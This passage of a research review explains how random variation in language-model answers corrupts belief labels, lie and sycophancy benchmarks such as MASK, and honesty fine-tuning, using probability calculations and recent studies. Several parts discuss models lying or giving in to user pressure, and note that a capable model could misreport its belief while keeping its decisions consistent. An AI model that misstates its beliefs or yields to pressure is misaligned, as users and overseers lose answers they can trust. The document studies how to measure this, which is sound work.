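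Survey researchers have to worry that people will remember the question, learn something relevant between interviews or drop out. Trainers can avoid these problems by starting a new conversation each time they ask the model a question, with the same weights and no memory of earlier answers. They can therefore measure the distribution of its answers much more precisely than a pollster can, but they still need a standard for deciding when that distribution amounts to a belief.

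### Philosophical criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria. They apply them to representations inside a model, meaning patterns in its activations that mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the truth, the representation is mostly right.
- Coherence: the representation roughly follows the rules of logic or probability, also works for compound sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
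- Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The accuracy criterion allows some false beliefs. A model can count as wrongly believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia if the same representation is right about most well-known facts.

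Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Economists can pay people according to how accurate their forecasts are, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. Nobody can pay a language model this way, and it's unclear whether it would care about the money. But researchers can inspect every activation in the model, which they can't do with a person.

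Looking inside a model is not enough to identify a belief if researchers use only one criterion, such as accuracy. Earlier researchers had trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to separate true sentences from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is also insufficient on its own, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent.

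By these criteria, U is a better candidate for a belief than W. A model can coherently be 55% confident in "yes" and 45% in "no", and U's share stays the same when the wording changes. W fails the rewording test, at least judging by the model's answers. However, MASK, with its three repeats, is more likely to reject U than W.

However, the answers to W might change while the model's internal representation stays the same. The fixed-belief reading would then be correct, but the trainer would have to find the belief in the activations because averaging the answers wouldn't recover it.

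### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Another approach, which philosophers call interpretationism, judges beliefs by behaviour. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Three studies test this approach on language models by comparing the models' stated confidence with their decisions.

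Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results, in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They took the probability either from the model's written reply or from the probabilities it gave to the tokens for true and false. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's odds and told it to place a bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on "yes" if the market's odds imply 45%.

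The models bet on the side their stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Lack of betting skill doesn't explain this for the stronger models. When offered bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, six of the seven models always chose the right side.

When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how to value gains, the models still chose the same side of the bet about 85–90% of the time. This consistency may reflect a steady belief that the stated probabilities fail to capture, but the sample prompt in the paper illustrates only a bet on "yes", and a model that copied the example would also bet consistently. The betting prompt also showed market odds that the models hadn't seen when they stated their confidence, so their estimates may have changed in between. The study is good evidence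 against treating an older model's stated probability as its belief, but weaker evidence that these models have no beliefs.

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from three open models at temperature 1 and measured the share that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. They then challenged the model's answer, for example by telling it that the answer was incorrect. The models generally defended an answer more often when more of the samples agreed with it. For each model, the rank correlation averaged between 0.57 and 0.68 over four sets of questions, although it was close to zero for two of the models on graduate-level science. Each correlation came from only ten groups of answers, so the individual figures are noisy. Still, the averages favour the confidence reading, in which agreement partly indicates how firmly a model holds an answer.

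Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed tests that require no assumptions about a model's goals. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They used four medical tasks, each with 200 cases and five repetitions.

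If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should reflect all the model's information about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Researchers who know the probability should therefore predict the true diagnosis no better after learning the decision. The decision should also change in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that any reasonably rational agent that reports its belief truthfully will meet both conditions, even if its choices are partly random.

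All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the decision always carried some extra information. The last column of the table shows how much the error in predicting the diagnosis fell once the decision was known. The other columns show how much the stated probability varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternative framing told the model that its estimate would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

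| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Typical difference between framings | Error reduction from knowing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 15.2% |
| Average | 0.097 | 0.123 | 7.8% |

Changing the framing adds variation only for Llama, although the averages suggest a general effect. The typical difference is a root mean square, so two independent answers to the same prompt would differ by √2 times their standard deviation, or about 0.14. Llama's difference of 0.218 is well above this, while the other three models are below it. Llama's decisions also provided the most extra information. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the error reduction was too uncertain to rule out zero.

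The second test went better. Decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one, Llama on the fever task.

These results support the confidence reading for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, whose stated probabilities are noisy but useful, and support it much less for Llama 4 Scout. A third check by Yamin and colleagues shows that none of the models fits this reading perfectly. When asked for a patient's overall risk and for the risks in each subgroup, the models often gave inconsistent figures. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model is honest, since a capable model could misreport its belief and adjust its decisions to match.

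### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the confidence reading most directly. They assumed that a model has one hidden degree of belief, z, about each case, and tested how well z could account for many different responses. They used nine models and three tasks: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases with 16 prompts each, 3 about how likely something was and 13 about what to decide.

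The probability of answering "yes" to decision prompt j depends on z through

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j + b_j · log(z / (1 − z)),

where p is the probability of "yes" and b_j is positive. A higher degree of belief must therefore make "yes" more likely, but each prompt can have its own threshold and amount of randomness. The researchers estimated a_j and b_j on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's responses and predicted the rest.

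The predictions were scored by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference, so a single degree of belief was enough for these tasks.

For the best models, one stated probability predicted decisions nearly as well as all the other responses together, recovering over 90% of their predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other responses together give a concordance of 0.90, the single probability gives at least 0.86. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other responses, and the hidden number also predicted decisions less well.

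Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was at least one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would win two points or lose one. A rational agent that cares only about the average result would use the same threshold each time. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before accepting the bet, while the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little difference. This may explain part of what Pal and colleagues found, since a model can have a consistent degree of belief and still make bets that don't match the probabilities it states.

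The confidence reading is therefore well supported for strong models in 2026. A trainer who records a flat "yes" for a question like U would discard information that the model could have stated and that also guides its decisions. The evidence is weaker for small models. The smallest model that Smolin and Wilder tested has 4 billion parameters, twice as many as the Gemma model that Chen and colleagues trained for honesty.

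All three studies mainly concern uncertain events and diagnoses, for which a probability is a natural answer. Honesty training often uses established facts, such as the year a bridge opened, and a model's answers about these may vary for different reasons. High concordance shows only that a model ranks cases consistently. It can reliably rank one patient as higher risk than another and still have no settled view about a patient near the middle of the risk range.

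### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model may form its belief while reasoning about a question. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per task, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five stated probabilities from each piece. If the model were only reporting a belief it already had, the probabilities should have varied about as much within one piece of reasoning as between pieces. Instead, about half of the variation for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

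The model's weights still influenced its answers, since responses that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict those that followed another, though less well than responses that shared the same reasoning. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account, in that the model starts with tendencies from its training, and the considerations it happens to write down raise or lower its confidence.

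Answers that continue the same reasoning share the variation it introduces, just as answers to the same wording of a question do. Suppose half the variance comes from the reasoning and half from the final answer. Averaging five answers that continue the same reasoning reduces the variance to 60% of that of a single answer, while averaging five answers that each follow separate reasoning reduces it to 20%. The three-step recipe of Chua and colleagues samples one reasoned response per question, so its training target reflects whatever view the model reached in that response.

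## How does an unstable answer become a wrong label?

A trainer who samples one answer to a neutral prompt and records it as the model's belief will sometimes pick an answer that the model rarely gives. The simplest standard for counting these errors is the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to neutral prompts. By this standard, a label that differs from the modal answer is wrong even if it matches the facts. On the no-belief reading, even the modal answer is a wrong target for U, so the error rates below assume that the modal answer is worth recovering.

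### One sample or five

If a model gives its modal answer with probability p, a single sample misses it with probability 1 − p. A majority vote over five samples misses it only when at least three of them give the other answer, which has probability

10p²(1 − p)³ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)⁵.

The table shows how often each kind of label is wrong.

| Question | One sample | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
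|---|---|---|---|
| S (95% "yes") | 5% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| L (70% "yes") | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| U (55% "yes") | 45% | 41% | 31% |

Voting amplifies any lead the most common answer has. Five samples nearly eliminate the errors on S and roughly halve them on L, but barely reduce them on U.

With real models, question sets contain a mixture of such questions. On one set, Faghih and colleagues found that the most common verdict on a model's answers applied to an average of 94.7% of paraphrases for GPT-4.1, 87.6% for Llama-3 8B and 84.0% for Qwen-3 0.6B. An average near 88% could come from a set in which 70% of the questions resemble S and 30% resemble L. One sample per question would then give 12.5% wrong labels, nearly three-quarters of them on questions like L. Taking the majority of five samples would reduce the error rate to 5%, with almost all the remaining errors on questions like L.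 A low overall error rate can therefore occur even when one group of questions has very poor labels.

### False accusations of lying

Unstable answers also cause errors when a trainer or benchmark compares a neutral answer with a pressured one and calls any difference a lie. Suppose pressure has no effect on the model, so both answers come from the same distribution. The probability that one answer is "yes" and the other "no" is then 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% for S, 42% for L and 49.5% for U. A model that ignores pressure would therefore be labeled as lying on almost half of the questions like U.

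On L, half of these false accusations occur because the neutral sample was the rarer answer, "no", and the model then gave its usual "yes" under pressure. In the other half, the neutral sample was "yes" and the pressured sample was "no". Using the majority of five neutral answers as the label lowers the false accusation rate on L from 42% to 37%, and even a perfect label would leave it at 30%. Reducing it further requires sampling several pressured answers as well.

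MASK's "no belief" rule reduces the number of false lie labels by excluding items on which the neutral answers conflict. If the three repeats were its only check, the share of all items wrongly labeled as lies would fall to about 12% for both items like L and items like U. However, a third of the L items that passed the check would still be wrongly labeled as lies.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed short conversations to eleven leading models, each with a moral question, a recorded answer, pushback from the user and a request to answer again. In some replays, the recorded answer was one that the same model had given in only a minority of its earlier samples. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, nine of the ten models in the main comparison abandoned these answers 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than they did without the pushback, almost regardless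 of what the user said. Huang and Zhang conclude that such changes mostly show a model returning to its usual answer. A scorer who knew only the recorded answer, not how often the model gave it, would say the model had given in to the user.

### Too few samples, or the wrong majority

A majority vote can be wrong because the trainer took too few samples, or because the model's most frequent answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors in models that train on questions without answer keys by treating the majority answer among their own samples as correct.

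Let ρ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and let V be the probability that a majority of m samples differs from the answer the model gives most often in the long run. For a question with two possible answers:

- If ρ is above 1/2, the long-run majority is correct, and the label is wrong with probability V.
- If ρ is below 1/2, the long-run majority is wrong, and the label is wrong with probability 1 − V.

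Using a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, Wang and colleagues prove that

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but slowly when ρ is close to 1/2. It's also loose. When one answer has a 70% share, the bound requires 38 samples to guarantee an error below 5%, although about 15 are enough. At a 55% share, it requires about 600, although about 270 are enough.

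If a model gives the wrong answer more than half the time, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the label more likely to be wrong. For example, if the model answers correctly 30% of the time, a label from a single sample has a 30% chance of being correct, while a label from a majority vote over five samples has only a 16% chance.

The experiments fit this account. On an 83-problem mathematics contest, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 made the labels steadier during training. On a harder contest, nearly all the labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model were wrong, and they stayed wrong while agreement among its samples rose towards 100%. Without outside information, a trainer generally can't tell a correct majority from a wrong one. Wang and colleagues propose reweighting training examples by agreement, which therefore addresses only sampling error.

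The same arithmetic applies to honesty as to accuracy if we replace the correct answer with the model's general answer, the one it gives most often across all reasonable neutral wordings. A label can then be wrong because the trainer took too few samples, or because the majority answer to the chosen wording differs from the general answer. Taking more samples of that wording reduces only the first error.

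On W, the majority of five answers is "yes" 99% of the time under the first wording and 6% of the time under the second. Suppose again that half of all neutral wordings behave like the first and half like the second. The model's general answer is then "yes", which it gives 55% of the time across wordings. The table shows how often different labels would fail to match that general answer if the trainer picked wordings at random.

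| Labelling method for W | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| One sample | 45% |
| Majority of 5 samples from one wording | 48% |
| Very many samples from one wording | 50% |
| Majority of 5, each from a different random wording | 41% |

Repeating one wording makes the label slightly worse, because voting magnifies the effect of that wording. Taking one sample from each of five wordings instead makes W a question like U. The label is still poor, but the trainer can see that the answers disagree.

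### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that each question has two possible answers, that the model gives each answer with a fixed probability, and that the samples are independent. The false accusation rate also requires the neutral and pressured answers to be independent of each other.

Answers from separate conversations at temperature 1 come close to meeting these conditions. Answers that continue the same reasoning don't, and neither do repeated answers at temperature 0.

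When a question has more than two possible answers, two samples differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. If the most common answer has a 55% share and three others have 15% each, a model that ignores pressure appears to lie 63% of the time. On a yes/no question where the most common answer also has a 55% share, it appears to lie 49.5% of the time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets similar conditions for separating the effects of the item, the wording and the repetition. The wordings must all measure the same thing, and the random effects must be independent.

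### Scores that count any lapse

Noise has a larger effect on measures that give a model many chances to fail. MASK also has a ten-run measure alongside its main score. Ren and colleagues give a model the same pressure prompt ten times and count the item as a lie if any of the ten statements contradicts the model's belief. This is a sensible test for a system that will face the same pressure repeatedly, when a single lie could do damage. But it also counts an item as a lie if one statement contradicts the belief by chance.

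Suppose a model's belief on S is "yes" and pressure has no effect, so each pressured answer still has a 5% chance of being "no". The probability of at least one "no" in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. On L, with "yes" as the recorded belief, that probability is 97%.

The first two columns of figures below are results that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. The last column is a calculation from them. It assumes that a model always lies on some items and, on each run of the others, has the same small probability r of appearing to lie. The two published rates then determine r through

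1 − (ten-run rate) = (1 − one-run rate)(1 − r)⁹.

| Model | Lies, one run | Lies, ten runs | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 57.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 3.3% |

A lapse rate r of 4.4% per run would be enough to produce the 18.5-point rise in GPT-4o's rate. That is less than the chance disagreement on S, the stable question. The calculation can't show that noise caused the increase, since real but infrequent lies would have the same effect. It also averages r over all items, including those without a recorded belief. Those items can't count as lies, so the lapse rate on the others must be higher.

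Noise could also distort comparisons between models. When Ren and colleagues exclude items without a belief, the link between computing power and lying remains on the one-run measure but disappears on the ten-run measure. They interpret the weaker correlation on ten runs as evidence that larger models, when honest, are more consistently honest. But small models' answers are less stable, so over ten runs they would also contradict the recorded belief by chance more often. Asking the neutral question ten more times and counting any answer that contradicts the recorded belief would help separate the two explanations.

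### Measuring the noise floor

That comparison measures a noise floor, the rate at which answers differ when nothing that should matter has changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and then changed the patient's gender in each one. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

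When Yang and colleagues applied the same comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the floor. But the method still detected a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

An honesty study can use pressure instead of a change of gender. The harmless change should be about as large as the pressured one, since larger edits probably disturb the answer more. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the share of tokens that each edit changed. They also tried adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence, which is more like a pressured prompt that adds a remark from the user. To test a difference in rates, they repeatedly resampled the questions and counted how often the targeted edit still changed more answers than the harmless one.

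Repeating the neutral question in the same words usually gives too low a floor. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated samples of one wording with answers to different wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Answers to different wordings differed more often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all its answers were marked wrong.

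If a researcher subtracted 6.6% from a comparison in which the wording also changed, about 10 points of ordinary wording sensitivity could be mistaken for an effect of pressure. The gap is larger for W, where repeating the first wording gives a floor of 18%. If the pressured prompt used the second wording, the answers would differ 74% of the time even if pressure had no effect.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, report that harmless prompt changes produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as reruns at temperature 0. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares the spread of individual task results with the spread of scores averaged over 150 tasks. Their figures imply that, for the smaller Llama model, about 3% of results differed between prompt versions and 0.1% between reruns. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were about 3% and 1%, and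 for the larger Llama model both were about 1%. These tasks also tested whether models called software tools correctly, so the figures are at best a rough guide to answers about facts.

### Subtracting the floor

Subtracting the floor gives the right average when pressure has no effect, but it underestimates real effects on unstable questions. Suppose pressure lowers the share of "yes" from p to q. A neutral and a pressured answer then differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the floor of 2p(1 − p) leaves

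(2p − 1)(p − q).

The true change is p − q, but the result is that change multiplied by 2p − 1, which makes it too small. If pressure lowers the share of "yes" on L from 70% to 20%, the true change is 50 points but the result is 20. For a 50-point fall on U, the result is 5. This happens because some labels are wrong. Whenever the single neutral sample happens to be "no", a real move towards "no" is labelled as honesty.

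A better method is to fix one label, preferably the majority of many neutral answers, and compare it with both the pressured answers and some fresh neutral answers. If the label is the modal answer, the two error rates differ by exactly p − q. Because this only works for groups of answers, it can show that pressure changed a model's answers on 20% more occasions, but not which statements were lies.

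Huang and Zhang use a version of this method. They replay each conversation with and without the user's pushback and keep everything else the same, including the model's earlier answer. On the hardest arithmetic questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback. Without this comparison, they would have attributed all of these changes to the user.

The floor must match the design of the test. MASK asks for the belief and the pressured statement in separate conversations, so 2p(1 − p) is the natural floor for comparing one neutral answer with one pressured answer. In Huang and Zhang's conversations, the model can see its earlier answer and tends to repeat it. On their hardest arithmetic questions, three other models changed at most 1.1% of their answers without pushback, while independent samples would have disagreed 27–41% of the time. Subtracting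 the independent rate in these conversations would hide most real effects of pressure.

Unstable answers are also easier to sway with pressure. After subtracting the control, Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's answers were mixed than on questions where all 21 of its samples agreed.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by sampling answers to each question 50 or 100 times before suggesting a new wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted the suggestion 7.0% of the time when all its samples had agreed and 77.2% of the time when they hadn't. The study had no control without pressure. But it counted only switches to the suggested option, which was picked at random from the wrong ones, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large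 gap. A trainer therefore can't dismiss every difference on an unsettled question as noise.

### False labels from steady answers

A model's answer can also be wrongly labelled a lie because the prompt changed what the model believes, which is a separate problem from unstable answers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning, and they argue that its belief about itself had really changed. If so, comparing its answer with one from a neutral conversation would wrongly label it a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding pressure prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

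A model may also treat the pressured prompt as fiction. Given a MASK scenario about a secret service agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its false reply with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if it were writing a story. In both kinds of case, the neutral and pressured answers can each be perfectly stable, so repeating the neutral prompt would give a noise floor of zero without removing the false label. Smith and colleagues also note that MASK was designed to measure how often models lie, which is less demanding than labelling individual replies for a lie detector.

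## What do noisy targets do to the model during training?

The model answers "yes" to question L 70% of the time, so a single sampled label differs from the modal answer 30% of the time. Training on such labels isn't necessarily harmful. With enough labels sampled at temperature 1, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer "yes" 70% of the time under pressure, as it already does on neutral prompts. Training on the modal answer instead pushes it towards answering "yes" every time.

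### Single draws and modal answers

Let p be the share of "yes" among the model's neutral answers, and let q be the probability of "yes" that the model in training gives on the pressured prompt. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log q when the target is "yes" and −log(1 − q) when it is "no". If the trainer draws targets at temperature 1, a share p of them will be "yes", so the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

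Training with the whole answer distribution as the target would minimise the same expression, so the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, is also the same on average.

Let z = log(q / (1 − q)) be the model's log-odds of "yes". The slope of the loss with respect to z is q − 1 for a "yes" target and q for a "no" target. If each target is "yes" with probability p, the average slope is p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p. This is zero when q = p, so a 55/45 question stays at 55/45. If every target is "yes", the slope is q − 1, which is negative for any q below 100%, so training keeps pushing q towards 100%.

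A majority vote falls in between, because the less common answer sometimes wins. The table shows the share of "yes" at which the loss is lowest, assuming the trainer keeps drawing new answers.

| Target | S | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw at temperature 1 | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| Majority of 5 | 99.9% | 84% | 59% |
| Majority of 25 | Almost 100% | 98% | 69% |
| Modal answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

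Sampling at a lower temperature also favours the common answer. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that gives one-word answers would output "yes" for L 77% of the time. Greedy answers, such as those in the AI agents' method that Chen and colleagues tested, are close to modal targets.

For W, the result depends on how the trainer pairs the prompts. In the three-step recipe, the pressured prompt normally repeats the wording of the neutral one. Single draws then train the model to keep saying "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 20% under the other. Using the majority answer from five draws would move those shares to 99% and 6%, making the answer depend even more on the wording. The single-draw result fits what Chua and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose neutral answers varied across paraphrases about as much after training as before.

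The 30% of labels on L that are "no" may or may not be errors, depending on how we interpret the model's unstable answers. If the split reflects the model's confidence, single draws are a fair sample of the right target, and training on the most common answer makes the model overconfident. If the model has a fixed belief that it sometimes misreports, the most common answer is the better label, and training on single draws preserves the model's mistakes.

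Researchers who train models on human opinions face the same choice. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) describes three ways to represent a group's answers: the full distribution, only the most popular answer, or copies of each answer in proportion to its frequency. Training on the copies gives the same average gradient as training on the full distribution.

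In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare training on every label with training on majority votes, for datasets with several human labels per example. In their basic mathematical model, a classifier that learns from every label recovers the right probabilities. One that learns from majority votes becomes overconfident, because it learns how often a majority would choose a label rather than how often one person would. Its log-odds grow roughly with the square root of the number of labels per example. But majority votes are more robust when the classifier's assumed form doesn't match the way people label. In that case, collecting more labels per example still makes the classifications more precise if the classifier learns from majority votes, but helps little if it learns from every label.

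### Using the same labels as rewards

Reinforcement learning treats single draws differently. Suppose the trainer draws one neutral answer as the label and gives the model a reward of 1 whenever its pressured answer matches. On average, "yes" earns p and "no" earns 1 − p. The slope of the average reward with respect to z is

q(1 − q)(2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. The model therefore moves towards "yes" every time, even on U. It moves slowly there, because 2p − 1 is only 0.1, compared with 0.4 on L and 0.9 on S.

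Switching from supervised fine-tuning to rewards can therefore train the model toward the most common answer instead of the distribution of answers, even when the labels stay the same. Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which keeps the probability of the most common answer below 100%.

### Few draws, repeated passes and memorised labels

These averages assume that new answers are drawn throughout training, but the three-step recipe draws one answer per question and keeps it. A model that memorises this label will repeat it every time. On U, 55% of training runs would produce a model that always answers "yes", and the rest would produce one that always answers "no". The 55% rate of "yes" would then hold only as an average across runs.

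Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide a way to measure this effect. They use the probability that two independently drawn answers match, which is 50.5% for U before training and 100% after memorisation. They show that the expected gap between a trained model and its target has three parts:

- the variance between training runs, which always makes answers more concentrated;
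- the square of the average error, which does the same;
- a term for how the average error lines up with the target, which can work in either direction.

For the memorised label on U, the average error is zero, so variance accounts for the whole gap of 49.5 points.

More data shrinks the gap. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual people's answers to three large surveys. Before training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough data, all four came close to the human level on all three surveys. But surveys collect many people's answers to each question. If a model memorised only five draws on U, its share of "yes" would typically be 22 points above or below 55%.

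The classic evidence on memorisation comes from image classifiers. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a network trained on photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and later memorised the wrong ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) cites several studies, the earliest from 2017, that found the same order of learning, and suggests stopping training early. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes another approach, in which the trainer keeps the examples that look clean at each stage and drops more of the others as training goes on.

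A network can memorise random labels and still learn something useful. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on entirely random labels while varying the images. Only the last layers memorised the labels, while the earlier ones still learned useful features.

The analogy with photographs works for one part of honesty training. Ignoring a user's hint is a pattern across the whole dataset, so a model can learn it early. The model can learn whether U happened to be labelled "yes" or "no" only by memorising it, because that label is specific to one question. Stopping training early may therefore preserve the resistance to hints before the model memorises the label for U. None of these image studies tested this in a language model.

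The trainer can control the number of passes over the data. Irpan and colleagues made a single pass for sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026) made three with their version of the same method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Writing several pressured prompts around one sampled answer has much the same effect as extra passes, since the model trains on the same draw each time. Sampling a new answer to the neutral prompt for each pressured prompt would provide extra draws instead.

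### Why independent errors partly cancel

At each update, the training program adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts and then changes weights that affect the answers to all of them. A wrong label on one question may have little effect if the errors on other questions push those weights in different directions.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They compared rewards based on the correct answers with rewards based on the majority answer among the model's own samples. An error in their study is therefore a majority answer that is mathematically wrong, whether or not the model believes it. They write the majority-vote update as

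G_vote = (1 − β) G_correct + E,

where G_correct is the update from correct answers and E is at right angles to it. They call β shrinkage, because it mainly makes the step in the correct direction smaller, much as a lower learning rate would. They call the size of E, relative to G_correct, misdirection. Only misdirection turns the update away from the correct direction.

Suppose 200 labels in a batch are wrong and each adds an error of one unit. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √200, or 14 units. If they all point the same way, it is 200. The correct gradients do share a direction, so they grow almost in proportion to the batch once it's large enough. Wilson and colleagues show that, for large batches, misdirection approaches

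e × (s_E / s_G) × √(ρ_E / ρ_G).

Here e is the share of prompts with a wrong label, s_E and s_G are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct gradients, and ρ_E and ρ_G are the average alignments between pairs of errors and between pairs of correct gradients. The limit is zero if ρ_E is zero, however common the errors are, but if ρ_E is positive, larger batches can't reduce misdirection below the limit.

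If each 0-or-1 reward r flips independently with probability e, its average becomes (1 − 2e)r + e. The training method subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the constant e, so the expected update is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. Flipping 30% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40% of its correct size but leaves it in the same direction.

To check the theory, the team took five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and computed a separate gradient for each response, compressed to about 65,000 numbers. They could then recombine the same gradients to get the update for any reward. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for the random choice of prompts, the cosine between updates based on majority-vote answers and updates based on correct answers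 was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

They also flipped equal shares of the correct rewards in two ways, either at random or by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the corrected cosine for the smallest model. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1, and the figure for 30% random flips was too noisy for a confidence interval.

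| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips also left the update's direction intact on the other models, while the length rule lowered the cosine on all of them. At 30%, the rule turned the smallest model's update slightly away from the correct direction.

Part of the explanation is that a question's own label has little effect on the model's answer to it. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts, but the combined update still raised the expected correctness of 82% of them.

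Training on correct labels still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. Wilson and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on 500 new problems after 20 steps. Its accuracy on single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with correct labels. The gap was wider when they scored the majority of 64 answers. That accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on correct labels. The errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. These runs were short, and even if the update is right at each step, two long runs could end with different results.

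### How far this carries over to honesty labels

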